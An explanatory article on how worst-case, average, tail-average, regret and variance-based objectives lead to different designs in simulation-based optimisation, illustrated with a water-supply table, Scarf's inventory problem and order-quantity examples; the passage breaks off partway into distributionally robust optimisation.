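# Worst-case versus average objectives in simulation-based optimisation for safety

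## What are the rival objectives, and what does each choose?

Simulation-based optimisation is the search for the best design of a system when the only way to learn how a design performs is to run a computer model of it. The design is whatever the decision-maker controls, such as a structure, a plan, an operating policy or a drug dose. Each scenario is one possible setting of all the factors the decision-maker does not control, such as demand, weather or the rate at which a part wears out. The simulator gives each design one result per scenario, and a design that does well in one scenario can do badly in another. To find the best design, someone must choose an objective, which is a formula that combines a design's results into a single number.

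*Simulation optimization* (Amaran, Sahinidis and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field's algorithms, calls the expected value, or average, the most common objective and adds that someone who wants to limit risk could include a measure of variance. Robust optimisation, a neighbouring field that works with sets of possibilities instead of probabilities, mostly scores a design by its worst result. Sniedovich argues that this worst-case rule dominates the field in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule. Analysts from the two fields may well choose different designs using the same simulator.

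### How the search works

Shashaani's (2024) introductory tutorial, *Simulation Optimization*, uses the example of choosing where to base ambulances. Calls come in at random, the nearest idle ambulance drives to the scene at a random speed, and the crew treats the patient for a random time. The design x is a set of base locations, and a good design keeps response times short.

The search algorithm proposes a set of base locations, x. The program then fixes a scenario s (a winter of heavy snow, say), simulates many days of calls with those bases, using new random numbers each time, and averages the days into a payoff f(x, s), which is higher for faster responses. Repeating this for the other scenarios gives the row f(x, s₁), f(x, s₂), … , f(x, sₙ), which the objective reduces to a single score R(x). The algorithm compares R(x) with the scores of earlier designs and uses the comparison to choose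 the next x. It stops when the computing budget runs out or when further steps bring no worthwhile gain. The simulator can be a black box because, as Amaran and colleagues point out, many of these algorithms use only its inputs and outputs, not its equations or derivatives.

The winning design won partly because its simulated runs happened to go well, so its score is, on average, too high. Shashaani advises running the winner again many times after the search, on random numbers the search didn't use, and relying on the new score instead.

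### Noise inside a scenario, doubt about the scenario

That loop contains two sorts of uncertainty, and more computing helps with only one of them. He and Song (2024), in *Introductory Tutorial*, write the result of a single run as

Y(x; F) = η(x; F) + ε(x; F).

Here F is the input model, the probability distributions that feed the simulator, such as how often calls arrive and how long treatment takes. η is the mean result if F is right, and ε is the random variation in a particular run. Averaging over more runs reduces the error from ε, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. A single run of an oil-reservoir model can take hours (*Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, 2020). More runs can't show whether F is right, because F was estimated from limited data and only more data can improve it. The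 randomness in ε is usually called aleatory uncertainty, and the doubt about F is called epistemic uncertainty.

He and Song use a queue to show how errors in estimated inputs can lead to a bad decision. A service point admits at most k customers at a time, where k is between 5 and 11. Each customer served brings in revenue, and each customer's waiting time costs money. When arrivals are sparse and service is quick, a capacity of 11 earns more than a capacity of 5. If the true arrival rate is 1.1 and the true mean service time is 1.4, the best capacity is 6. An analyst whose data put those two parameters in a region where another capacity is best will choose that capacity instead, and more simulation runs will not correct the error. In a General Motors program that used simulation to decide which features to offer on its vehicles, the largest source of uncertainty in predicted market performance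 was also an estimated input, the company's survey-based estimate of what consumers wanted.

A scenario here is one possible version of F, or of anything else about the world that the analyst cannot determine, and the payoff f(x, s) is the mean result in that scenario, averaged over the noise. "Worst case" therefore means the worst scenario, not the worst run. Because f(x, s) is already an average over days, a set of ambulance bases with the best possible worst case can still have terrible days. Anyone who cares about those days has to build them into the payoff, for instance by measuring the slowest twentieth of responses instead of the mean response.

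The distinction hardly matters for the average-value objective, because averaging over runs and then over scenarios gives the same answer as averaging over everything at once, but it matters for every other objective below. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) describes two common responses when the analyst cannot collect more data: optimising a statistic that reflects the risk, or optimising the worst case over an uncertainty set, which contains the scenarios the analyst is prepared to consider.

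Sometimes no probabilities are available. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, use the term deep uncertainty for when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter most or what the outside conditions will be. The scenarios are then a list of plausible futures, not ranked by likelihood.

### Four designs and seven scores

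The payoffs below are invented. They could describe four plans for a town's water supply under four equally likely scenarios, the fourth of which is a long drought. Higher payoffs are better.

| Design | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lean | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| B, balanced | 80 | 75 | 70 | 45 |
| C, fortified | 55 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| D, uniformly poor | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

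The lean design has no slack and collapses in the drought. The fortified design puts so much into reserves that it is mediocre in every scenario, including the drought. Design D performs equally badly in every scenario.

The **average value** objective scores a design x by R(x) = Σ pₛ f(x, s), where pₛ is the probability of scenario s, here one quarter each. Design A scores highest with 70, followed by B with 67.5. This is the textbook objective when the probabilities are known and the payoff captures everything the decision-maker cares about. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026), for example, treats the problem as a Bayesian decision and selects the design with the best mean. If the probabilities are unknown, some analysts weight every scenario equally, following Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which Sinn (1980) defends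 for cases of complete ignorance.

The **worst-case, or maximin,** objective scores a design x by its lowest payoff, R(x) = minₛ f(x, s), and chooses the design that attains maxₓ minₛ f(x, s). Decision theorists call this lowest payoff the design's security level. The security levels are 10, 45, 50 and 40, so the objective chooses C. If a source measures losses instead of payoffs, the same rule minimises the largest loss and is called minimax.

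The rule comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, a paper he published in 1939 treated the two main problems of statistics, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, as cases of one general decision problem, and defined minimax decision rules. Wald developed the idea through the 1940s, and by the early 1950s, on Sniedovich's account, it was a mainstay of decision theory and had begun to spread into engineering, economics and management. Minimising the largest error is a much older idea, which Sniedovich traces to Johann Heinrich Lambert in the eighteenth century. Lambert stated it for land surveying and admitted to not knowing how to apply it in general. Wald's version adds the assumption that nothing is known about the true scenario except that it is on the list.

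Maximin does not use the fact that the four scenarios in the table are equally likely. It would still choose C if the drought had a one-in-a-million chance, as long as the drought stayed on the list. People have long disagreed about whether it is rational to decide this way, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared the rival criteria by their axioms.

**Hurwicz's rule** scores each design by a weighted average of its best and worst cases: R(x) = α maxₛ f(x, s) + (1 − α) minₛ f(x, s). The decision-maker sets α between 0 and 1 to reflect their optimism. At α = 0 the rule is maximin. Design C scores highest when α is below one sixth, B scores highest at α = 0.5, with 62.5, and A scores highest when α is above about 0.64.

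The **tail average, or CVaR,** is the mean payoff over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. He and Song write it as the expected payoff given that the payoff falls at or below a chosen quantile. For the worst half, which here means the two worst scenarios, A scores (80 + 10)/2 = 45, C scores 52.5 and B scores 57.5, so the rule chooses B. The worst quarter is a single scenario, so the rule becomes maximin and chooses C. Over the whole distribution, it is the plain average and chooses A.

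**Minimax regret** chooses the design whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of design x in scenario s is the best payoff any design y achieves there minus x's own payoff, maxᵧ f(y, s) − f(x, s). The best payoffs in the four scenarios are 100, 90, 80 and 50. Design A has zero regret except in the drought, where its regret is 40. Design C is best in the drought but has a regret of 45 in scenario 1. Design B is never best, but its regret never exceeds 20, so the rule chooses it. Sinn credits the rule to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951. Unlike under the other objectives, a design's score depends on which other designs are being compared.

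The **mean-variance** objective scores each design by its mean minus a penalty on the spread, for example R(x) = mean − λ × standard deviation. A wins when λ is below about 0.11. At λ = 1, B wins with a score of 54.0. C wins when λ is between roughly 1.2 and 6.4, and D wins above that or if the analyst minimises the variance alone.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 67.5 | 53.75 | 40 | A |
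| Worst payoff | 10 | 45 | 50 | 40 | C |
| Mean of the two worst | 45 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 40 | B |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | 55 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 40 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 40 | 20 | 45 | 60 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 34.6 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 40 | B |
| Standard deviation (lower is better) | 35.4 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 0 | D |

Nobody should build D. Designs B and C both beat it in every scenario, so D is dominated. Design A does not dominate D, because A scores 10 in a scenario where D scores 40. McPhail and colleagues write that when one design outperforms another in all scenarios, every robustness metric ranks the two the same way. This holds for the mean, the worst case, the tail average, Hurwicz's rule and regret, but not for a metric that puts enough weight on spread, which would rank D above B and C because D's payoff never varies. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper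 that mean-variance scores do not always rise when payoffs do.

Their framework is still the best way to see how the formulas are related. Each formula involves up to three decisions: whether to transform the payoffs first (into regrets, say), which scenarios to count, and how to combine the ones that count. The mean and maximin agree on the first decision, since both leave the payoffs alone. They differ on the second, where the mean counts all four scenarios and maximin counts only one. That difference is enough to change the choice from A to C, for reasons related to where each score peaks.

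Four rules in the table choose B because of these particular payoffs, so their agreement is not independent evidence for B. B does almost as well as C in the drought and has a mean almost as high as A's, so any rule that mixes the two concerns will favour it. If B's drought payoff were 20 instead of 45, only minimax regret would still choose it. The mean of the two worst payoffs and the mean minus one standard deviation would choose C, and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights would choose A.

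### Safety as the score, safety as a limit

The objectives so far build safety into the score, so a more cautious formula produces a more cautious design. The alternative is to set a safety limit that every design must meet, then optimise something else among the designs that meet it.

Sniedovich shows how to write such a limit inside the worst-case rule. If a design breaks the requirement in any scenario, its payoff there becomes minus infinity, so good results in other scenarios can't make up for it. Suppose the water planners require a payoff of at least 30 in every scenario and then choose by the mean. They would reject design A and choose B. If they raised the minimum to 48, only C would qualify. At 55 no design would, so they would have to either relax the requirement or find a fifth design.

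The two approaches are more similar than they look. Sniedovich rewrites maximin as a search for the largest number v such that some design has a payoff of at least v in every scenario. In the table, v is 50, and C is the design that meets it. Maximin counts only each design's worst payoff, whereas with a limit, the design with the best average is chosen from those that provide enough protection. Someone has to decide how much protection is enough.

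Often the limit applies to one quantity and the objective to another. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city looking for the cheapest plan that lets its water supply meet demand. For requirements of this kind, they recommend measures that record only whether a design passes. One is Starr's domain criterion, which in its simplest form is the share of scenarios in which the design meets the threshold. Because it ignores the size of a miss, it can rank designs oddly. With a threshold of 60, designs A and B tie because both pass in three scenarios out of four, although A misses by 50 in the drought and B by only 15. Designs C and D tie because neither ever passes, although C has the best worst case of the four designs.

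The effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to the average or to each scenario, as well as on its level. In the general formulation that Amaran and colleagues give, the constraints apply to expected values. If the average payoff must be at least 30, A easily meets the requirement with an average of 70, but it delivers only 10 in the drought. For the limit to hold in the drought, it has to apply to each scenario separately.

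Shashaani separates constraints that the analyst can check exactly, such as a cap on storage space, from those that only simulation can estimate. With the estimated kind, the planner can't be certain that a design is feasible. A design whose true payoff in the drought is 29 can pass a floor of 30 on a lucky set of runs. A planner who needs a true payoff of at least 30 has to set the floor somewhat higher, or run more simulations of the designs close to it.

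## Why does a worst-case objective move the optimum?

In the water-supply table, the lean design A is optimal under the average-value objective, and the fortified design C is optimal under the worst-case objective. One way to understand the difference is to treat maximin as a game in which the planner chooses a design, and then a second player, called nature, chooses the worst scenario for that design. Nature responds to A, B or C with the drought, so a planner who expects this builds C, the best design in a drought.

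Imagining Nature as an opponent who sees the design and then picks its worst scenario reproduces maximin exactly, even though a real drought doesn't depend on which reservoir a town has built. Because the planner prepares for this opponent, how much better a design performs outside its worst scenario has no effect on the choice. If design A's payoff in scenario 1 were 1,000 instead of 100, the planner would still build C.

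### The probabilities behind a worst-case choice

Averaging can lead to C too, if the drought is likely enough. Give scenario 4 a probability p and let the other three scenarios share the rest equally. The mean payoffs are then

A: 90 − 80p  
B: 75 − 30p  
C: 55 − 5p  
D: 40.

Design A has the highest mean when p is below 0.3, B when p is between 0.3 and 0.8, and C when p is above 0.8. With four equally likely scenarios, p is 0.25, just below the first threshold, so A beat B by only 2.5 points.

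Now suppose nature sets p first, and the planner then chooses the design with the highest mean payoff. That payoff is 90 at p = 0, 66 at p = 0.3, 51 at p = 0.8 and 50 at p = 1. It is lowest at p = 1, where the planner chooses C, so the design and payoff are the same as under maximin. Statisticians call the distribution that minimises this payoff least favourable. A worst-case planner therefore chooses the same design as an average-value planner who is certain of the drought, although any drought probability above 0.8 would also lead to that design.

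*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes the general version as a game in which nature chooses a probability distribution over the possible states of the world and the decision-maker chooses a decision rule. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its choice alone, the decision-maker's rule is minimax and also has the best average performance under nature's distribution. The same is true of minimax regret, with its own least favourable distribution.

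Lim and Park point out that the least favourable distribution depends on the criterion and on which options are available, so it isn't a forecast. A hydrologist's estimate of the chance of drought wouldn't change because an engineer had proposed another dam, but the least favourable probability might. Following a minimax rule fixed in advance means acting as if one's starting belief had been the least favourable distribution, updated on the data. Once the data arrive, a decision-maker who never believed that distribution may prefer to do something else. Lim and Park's example is a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule, then rejects a drug whose trial results satisfy it.

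### What the minimax theorem requires

The two versions of the game differ in who moves first. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so for any payoffs

maxₓ minₛ f(x, s) ≤ minₛ maxₓ f(x, s).

The left side is what the planner can guarantee when nature sees the design. The right side is what the planner gets by seeing the scenario before choosing. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. John von Neumann proved the first version in 1928. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates it for the case where each player chooses from a simplex, meaning all the ways of spreading probability over a finite list of options, and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. A saddle point then exists, which is a pair of choices at which the two sides are equal. The water table has a saddle point without any randomising, because C is the best design in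 the drought and the drought is C's worst scenario.

Sion's own theorem covers many more cases. The set of designs and the set of scenarios must both be convex, meaning that any blend of two options is also an option, and at least one set must be compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary problems). The payoff must not have separate peaks as the design varies with the scenario fixed, or separate dips as the scenario varies with the design fixed. It must also satisfy a mild continuity condition.

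Nature's half of these conditions is easy to meet, because the mean payoff is linear in the scenario probabilities. The planner's half often fails. The town has four designs and can't build something halfway between two of them, and a simulator's payoff can have many peaks. Consider three designs and two scenarios. Design E has a payoff of 0 in the first scenario and 10 in the second, F has 10 and 0, and G has 1 in both. G is the maximin choice. But whatever the probabilities, either E or F has a mean of at least 5, so a planner who maximises the mean would never choose G. With a fixed list of designs, the worst-case choice may therefore not maximise the mean under any beliefs about the scenarios, however pessimistic.

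### The pull towards the extremes

When the planner can vary a design continuously, the distance between the average-case and worst-case optima can be measured. Suppose the planner must choose a number x to match an unknown s, which is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, and the loss is (x − s)². The average-case objective chooses x = 1, the mean of s, where the expected loss is 9 and the worst loss is 81. The worst-case (minimax) objective chooses x = 5, where the loss is 25 in both scenarios. Moving from x = 1 to x = 5 cuts the worst loss by more than two thirds but nearly triples the expected loss.

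The minimax choice is x = 5. At x = 1, the worst scenario is s = 10, so increasing x reduces the worst loss. This continues until x = 5, where the losses from s = 0 and s = 10 are equal. Beyond 5, s = 0 is the worse scenario, and increasing x further raises the worst loss.

The same reasoning works for payoffs of other shapes. On a plot of payoff against x with one curve per scenario, the worst-case payoff at each x is the height of the lowest curve. Wherever a single curve is lowest, the planner can improve the worst case by moving x in the direction that raises that curve, until it peaks or meets a curve that is falling. In the water table, the optimum is at a peak, since C is the best drought design. When two scenarios call for opposite adjustments, the worst-case optimum is usually at a crossing, where both scenarios give equal payoffs.

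The least favourable probabilities are those for which the crossing minimises the expected loss. At x = 5, a small increase in x raises the loss from s = 0 as fast as it lowers the loss from s = 10, so the probabilities must be one half each. If the loss in the second scenario is multiplied by four, the crossing moves to about 6.7 and the least favourable probability of that scenario becomes one third. These probabilities depend on how steeply the losses rise, and evidence about s, including the estimated probability of 0.1, doesn't affect them.

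If the probability of s = 10 in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the average-value choice moves from 1 to 0.01, while the minimax choice stays at 5. If the probability of s = 10 instead stays at 0.1 and a third scenario, s = 20, takes probability 0.01 from s = 0, the average-value choice moves from 1 to 1.2, but the minimax choice doubles to 10. Adding a hundred scenarios between 0 and 10 would not move the minimax choice, because it depends only on the outermost scenarios, whatever their probabilities. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say robust optimisation can be too conservative in practice because it treats all possibilities equally and focuses only on the worst one. One response is to take the worst case over a set of probability distributions instead.

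The worst-case optimum can be far from the original one. *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (Hughes, Goerigk and Wright, 2018) illustrates this with a cost function of two variables, where the finished design may end up as much as half a unit from the intended one. If the design is built exactly as intended, the lowest cost is −20.8, at (2.8, 4.0). But overshooting that point by half a unit in either variable raises the cost to about 29. The design with the lowest worst-case cost, about 4.3, is at (−0.18, 0.29). The two optima are nearly five units apart in a square search area with sides of five units, so strengthening the original design a little would not have produced the second one.

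### Scarf's inventory problem

The classic example is an inventory model that Herbert Scarf published in 1958, which Kuhn and colleagues credit with pioneering optimisation against the worst-case distribution. A seller must order stock before knowing demand, and unsold stock is worthless. The seller knows the mean and standard deviation of demand but not the shape of its distribution. Each possible distribution corresponds to a scenario in the water example, and the payoff is the mean profit under that distribution.

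If the seller knew the demand distribution, the order that maximises average profit would be the quantity that demand stays at or below with probability η. Here η = 1 − c/p is the share of the selling price p that is profit when each unit costs c to buy. With a cost of 2 and a price of 10, η is 0.8. If demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the best order is about 125.

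Scarf's seller instead maximises the lowest expected profit over all distributions with that mean and standard deviation. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the solution. Over most of the range, nature's worst reply to an order q puts all the demand on two values, q ± √((q − μ)² + σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. At the lower value the seller is left with unsold stock, and at the higher one the seller misses sales. The best order against that reply is

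q* = μ + (σ/2)(2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)),

which comes to 122.5 here. The worst-case demand is then 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2. Under that distribution, every order from 85 to 160 earns the same expected profit of 680, so the seller has no reason to move. This is again a balance between two opposing errors.

The next table compares the two orders, keeping the price at 10 and changing the purchase cost.

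| Purchase cost | η | Average-value order, normal demand | Scarf's worst-case order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.50 | 0.05 | 50.7 | 0 |
| 8.00 | 0.20 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| 5.00 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2.00 | 0.80 | 125.2 | 122.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 149.3 | 161.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 169.8 | 247.7 |

Optimising for the worst case doesn't always mean buying less. Scarf's order is above the mean when profit is more than half the price and below it when profit is less than half. In the middle of the table, Scarf's order is closer to the mean than the ordinary solution is, and the two orders differ more at the ends.

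At the bottom of the table, where stock is almost free, the worst case that matters is a surge in demand. Das and colleagues show that a seller maximising average value would place the same order as Scarf's at every cost if they believed demand followed one particular heavy-tailed distribution, a form of Student's t with infinite variance. They also tested the rule on exponential and lognormal demand contaminated with a heavy-tailed component. At high values of η, the worst-case order did better than the order designed for the uncontaminated distribution, even when the contamination was small. A seller who uses the worst-case order despite having good reason to rule out such surges pays for stock that won't sell.

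The zero in the first row comes from a different distribution, also consistent with the mean and standard deviation, in which demand is 109 with probability 0.917 and zero otherwise. If stock costs more than 91.7% of the price, any order loses money on average under that distribution, so Scarf's seller orders nothing. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, interpret the 0.917 as the implied probability that there is any demand, which the seller compares with the ratio of cost to price.

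Scarf's rule orders nothing over a wider range of η when demand is more variable relative to its mean. In Scarf's original comparison, with mean and variance both 50, the worst-case order was very close to the order for normal demand when η was between 0.05 and 0.95. With exponential demand, the standard deviation equals the mean, and the rule orders nothing when η is below 0.5 and roughly the mean when η is just above it. A seller who knew the distribution would order about 69% of the mean when η is near 0.5. Das and colleagues cite experiments by Wang, Glynn and Ye that also found a larger gap for exponential demand.

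### When both objectives choose the same design

The worst-case and average objectives have the same optimum whenever the same design is optimal under both the estimated and the least favourable probabilities. This happens in the water table when the drought probability is above 0.8, and in the squared-loss example when the two scenarios are equally likely.

The worst-case and average objectives are certain to share an optimum if one design is best in every scenario, as B would be if D were the only alternative. Another design may tie with that design on the worst case but can't do better.

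The objectives can also agree when the same scenario is the worst for every design, provided that it also determines which design has the highest average. Every design's lowest payoff in the table is its drought payoff, so maximin compares only the drought payoffs. At a drought probability of one quarter, however, A's advantage in the other three scenarios outweighs its failure in the drought. A higher probability or a more serious failure would change that. If the four scenarios remain equally likely but running out of water kills people, so that A's drought payoff is below −55 and B's is below −10, design C has the highest mean and the average-value objective agrees with maximin. Some of the apparent recklessness of averaging may therefore come from payoffs that understate how bad the disaster is.

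### Randomising between designs

Designs E and F have payoffs of (0, 10) and (10, 0) in the two scenarios, so each guarantees only 0. If the planner tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the expected payoff is 5 in either scenario, which is better than the guarantee of 1 from design G. The planner can't expect more than 5 when the scenarios are equally likely, so 5 is the value at which the two sides of von Neumann's theorem are equal.

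Randomising doesn't help maximin in the water table, because no design scores more than 50 in the drought, but it does help minimax regret. Choosing A with probability 3/11 and B with probability 8/11 cuts the largest expected regret from B's 20 to about 14.5. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that the lowest maximum expected regret from randomising is never higher than the lowest maximum regret from a fixed choice. In its model, the adversary knows the planner's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the adversary also knew the result, randomising between E and F would again guarantee nothing.

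For safety, it matters that 5 is only an expected value. A town that tosses the coin gets either 0 or 10, and if it builds E and the first scenario arrives, it gets the worse of the two. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) points out that the case for randomising is stronger when a decision-maker acts many times and cares about the total. Random inspections are an example. A water company with a hundred small towns could build E in half of them and F in the rest, without tossing a coin.

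*Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) presents GP-MRO, an algorithm that finds such a lottery when the payoffs are unknown and each evaluation is noisy. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the payoff, with a margin of error, for every combination of design and scenario, including those nobody has simulated. In each round, the algorithm gives more weight to scenarios in which the designs tried so far seem to do badly, then picks the design with the highest weighted average payoff, using optimistic estimates. It simulates that design in the scenario where the model's estimate is least certain and updates the model with the result. After the last round, it returns a lottery that gives each round's design an equal chance.

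The algorithm plays both sides of the game. The weights act as nature's probabilities, and the algorithm chooses each new design in response to them. Sessa and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the lottery's worst expected payoff comes within ε of the best possible after enough runs. For one standard class of smooth payoffs, the required number of runs grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving the permitted error takes more than four times as many runs. The number of scenarios matters much less because it enters only through its logarithm.

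The main test of GP-MRO was a simulated self-driving car approaching a slower car whose driver might steer either way. The fixed maximin choice was to brake and stay behind, because any fixed plan to overtake on one side does badly if the other driver steers to that side. GP-MRO's lottery chose at random between overtaking on the left and on the right. In 1,000 simulations of ten seconds each, the car using the lottery overtook 408 times and braked behind the other car in the rest, while the car using the fixed choice never overtook. On average, the car using the lottery finished 169.4 metres along the road, and the car using the fixed choice finished at 123.1 metres.

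Those figures measure progress more than safety. The score came from a formula that rewarded distance and penalised leaving the road or getting too close to the other car, and Sessa and colleagues planned to replace it with ratings from real users. Because the lottery guarantees only an expected score, good progress in one run can make up for a close approach in another. An engineer who cared mainly about the closest approach would have to set a limit on it or use it as the payoff.

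Sessa and colleagues also tried an objective that mixes the average and the worst case. They assumed a 20% chance that the other driver hadn't noticed the car and would go straight, and gave the worst case the remaining 80% of the weight. The lottery then favoured overtaking on the right, but the best fixed choice was still to brake.

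## What do variance and tail-average objectives do instead?

One way to be less cautious than maximin is to mix the average with the worst case, as Sessa and colleagues tried. An older approach in engineering is to prefer designs whose results vary little between scenarios.

### Taguchi's factors and the size of an order

The engineer Genichi Taguchi developed an approach based on the mean and variance of a design's results to help Toyota design cars that perform reasonably well in many circumstances. He separated control factors, which the engineer sets, from noise factors, which the engineer cannot set, and looked at how the result varies as the noise factors change. In simulation, the control factors make up the design and the noise factors make up the scenario. Dellino, Kleijnen and Meloni (2009), in *Robust Optimization in Simulation*, kept this division but dropped Taguchi's statistical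 methods, which many statisticians had criticised. Instead of merging the mean and variance into a single ratio, as Taguchi did, they minimise the mean cost while keeping its standard deviation below a threshold T, then vary T to see how mean cost and standard deviation trade off.

They tested the method on a textbook problem with a known answer, the economic order quantity. A firm that orders Q units at a time pays, per unit of time,

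C = aK/Q + ac + hQ/2.

Here a is the demand per unit of time, K the cost of placing an order, c the price of a unit and h the cost of keeping one unit in stock. Larger orders reduce ordering costs but increase storage costs, and the order size that minimises total cost is Q = √(2aK/h). With a = 8,000, K = 12,000, c = 10 and h = 0.3, the firm should order 25,298 units at a time, for a total cost of 87,589.

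Dellino and colleagues then made demand uncertain, with a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of 800. They treated the formula as a black box and ran it for 250 combinations of order size and demand. They fitted Kriging models to the results. These models predict the cost of an untried order size from the simulated costs, giving more weight to nearby points. One version of the method fitted separate models to the mean and standard deviation of the cost. The other fitted a single model to the cost and derived both statistics from its predictions.

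With a loose threshold of 8,600, the two versions recommended orders of 25,288 and 26,150, close to the classical answer of 25,298. With a tight threshold of 8,250, they recommended 34,940 and 29,995, which are 38% and 19% above the classical order. The threshold explains the whole difference. The classical order still minimises mean cost, because cost rises linearly with demand and its mean is therefore the cost at mean demand.

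The exact standard deviation is 8,000 + 9,600,000/Q. The 8,000 comes from the cost of the units themselves and doesn't depend on order size. The other part shrinks as orders grow, because the firm orders less often and so pays the ordering cost less often. An order of 38,400 would meet the tight threshold exactly. Both recommended orders are smaller and miss it slightly, with standard deviations of about 8,275 and 8,320. Dellino and colleagues warn that this can happen when the curves are estimates, and they resample the simulation results to see how far off an order might be.

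### When less spread is worse

The order of 34,940 misses its threshold, but its more serious problem is that a smaller order is better at practically any demand. If the firm wanted protection against a demand of 10,400, three standard deviations above the mean, the cheapest order would be 28,844. That order costs less than ordering 34,940 at every demand below about 12,600, which is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

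The larger order still has the smaller standard deviation, because it adds more to the cost when demand is low than when demand is high. Compared with 28,844, it costs about 510 more at a demand of 5,600 and about 160 more at 10,400. All the costs rise, but they move closer together. Variance penalises unusually cheap periods as well as unusually expensive ones.

The same defect explains why a heavy enough penalty on spread selects the dominated design D in the water table. Design C has a mean of 53.75 and a standard deviation of 2.165, so D, with its constant payoff of 40, has the higher score when

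53.75 − 2.165λ < 40,

which means λ > 6.35. D overtakes A much earlier, at about 0.85, and B at about 2.04.

The defect also appears at ordinary values of λ, not only above 6. Suppose an engineer improves C so that it yields 95 instead of 55 in scenario 1 and the same as before in every other scenario. The mean rises to 63.75, but the standard deviation rises to 18.2. With λ = 1, the score falls from 51.6 to 45.6, so the objective penalises a pure improvement.

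Mean minus λ standard deviations is not monotone, meaning that raising a payoff can lower the score. If the payoff in a scenario of probability p rises by a small amount δ, the mean rises by pδ. The standard deviation changes by about pδz, where z is the number of standard deviations by which that scenario's payoff exceeds the mean. The score therefore changes by about pδ(1 − λz), which is negative when z is greater than 1/λ. With λ = 1, any small improvement to a payoff already more than one standard deviation above the mean lowers the score.

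The missing property also makes the search harder. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives an example in which the loss is the distance between a chosen point and a random point that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The loss has a single minimum in every scenario, and so does its average. But its standard deviation has several local minima and levels off far from the centre, so a search algorithm that minimises it can stop before reaching the lowest value.

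### Counting only the shortfalls

One fix is to measure only the deviations below the mean. The lower semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall, where payoffs above the mean have a shortfall of zero. It is 1.875 for C and 9.25 for the improved C. Subtracting it from the mean gives scores of 51.9 and 54.5, so the improvement now raises the score.

This works because a higher payoff in a good scenario affects the semideviation only by raising the mean, which increases every shortfall. If the mean rises by pδ, the semideviation rises by at most pδ, so the score cannot fall if λ is at most 1. A larger λ removes this guarantee, and D beats C again once λ exceeds about 7.3.

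Another repair replaces the standard deviation with the gap between the mean and the tail average. The score is then

mean − ε(mean − tail average) = (1 − ε) × mean + ε × tail average.

Neither ingredient falls when a payoff rises, so for any ε between 0 and 1 the mixture is monotone too.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Let β be the share of worst outcomes that the tail average covers. Many sources give the confidence level 1 − β instead, so their 95% CVaR is the average of the worst 5%. Banks also use value at risk, which is the payoff or loss at the edge of that tail. Two designs can have the same value at risk even if one does far more damage beyond the edge. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* lists this among the faults of value at risk, along with a tendency to discourage diversification.

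Finding a tail average seems to require sorting the outcomes first, and the order changes with every design. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids the sorting. For payoffs it is

tail average = maxₜ { t − (1/β) Σ pₛ max(t − f(x, s), 0) }.

The number t is a trial benchmark. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term but also increases every shortfall, which subtracts 1/β times the probability of falling short. The two effects balance when that probability equals β, so the best t is at the edge of the tail. For design B and the worst half, t = 70 leaves a single shortfall of 25 in the drought, and the formula gives 70 − 2 × ¼ × 25 = 57.5, the mean of B's two worst payoffs, 70 and 45. A benchmark of 60 gives 52.5, and one of 80 gives 55.

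The optimiser can choose x and t together in one maximisation. If payoffs are linear in the design, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves at large scale. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat finite lists of scenarios, where the tail can include only part of a scenario's probability. In the water table, for example, the worst 30% of outcomes consists of the drought and one fifth of the next-worst scenario's probability.

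A smaller share β makes the objective more cautious. As β falls from 1 (the mean) to 1/4 (maximin), the choice in the water table moves from A to B at 7/8 and from B to C at 1/3. No value of β leads to D. When outcomes vary continuously, shrinking the share never leaves a single worst scenario, but Anderson, Xu and Zhang show in *Varying Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits* that the tail average approaches the worst case as the share shrinks to zero, provided the tail satisfies a regularity condition.

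### The worst case over probabilities

Distributionally robust optimisation puts the uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. The planner chooses an uncertainty set U of probability distributions over the scenarios and solves

maxₓ min over Q in U of E_Q[f(x, s)],

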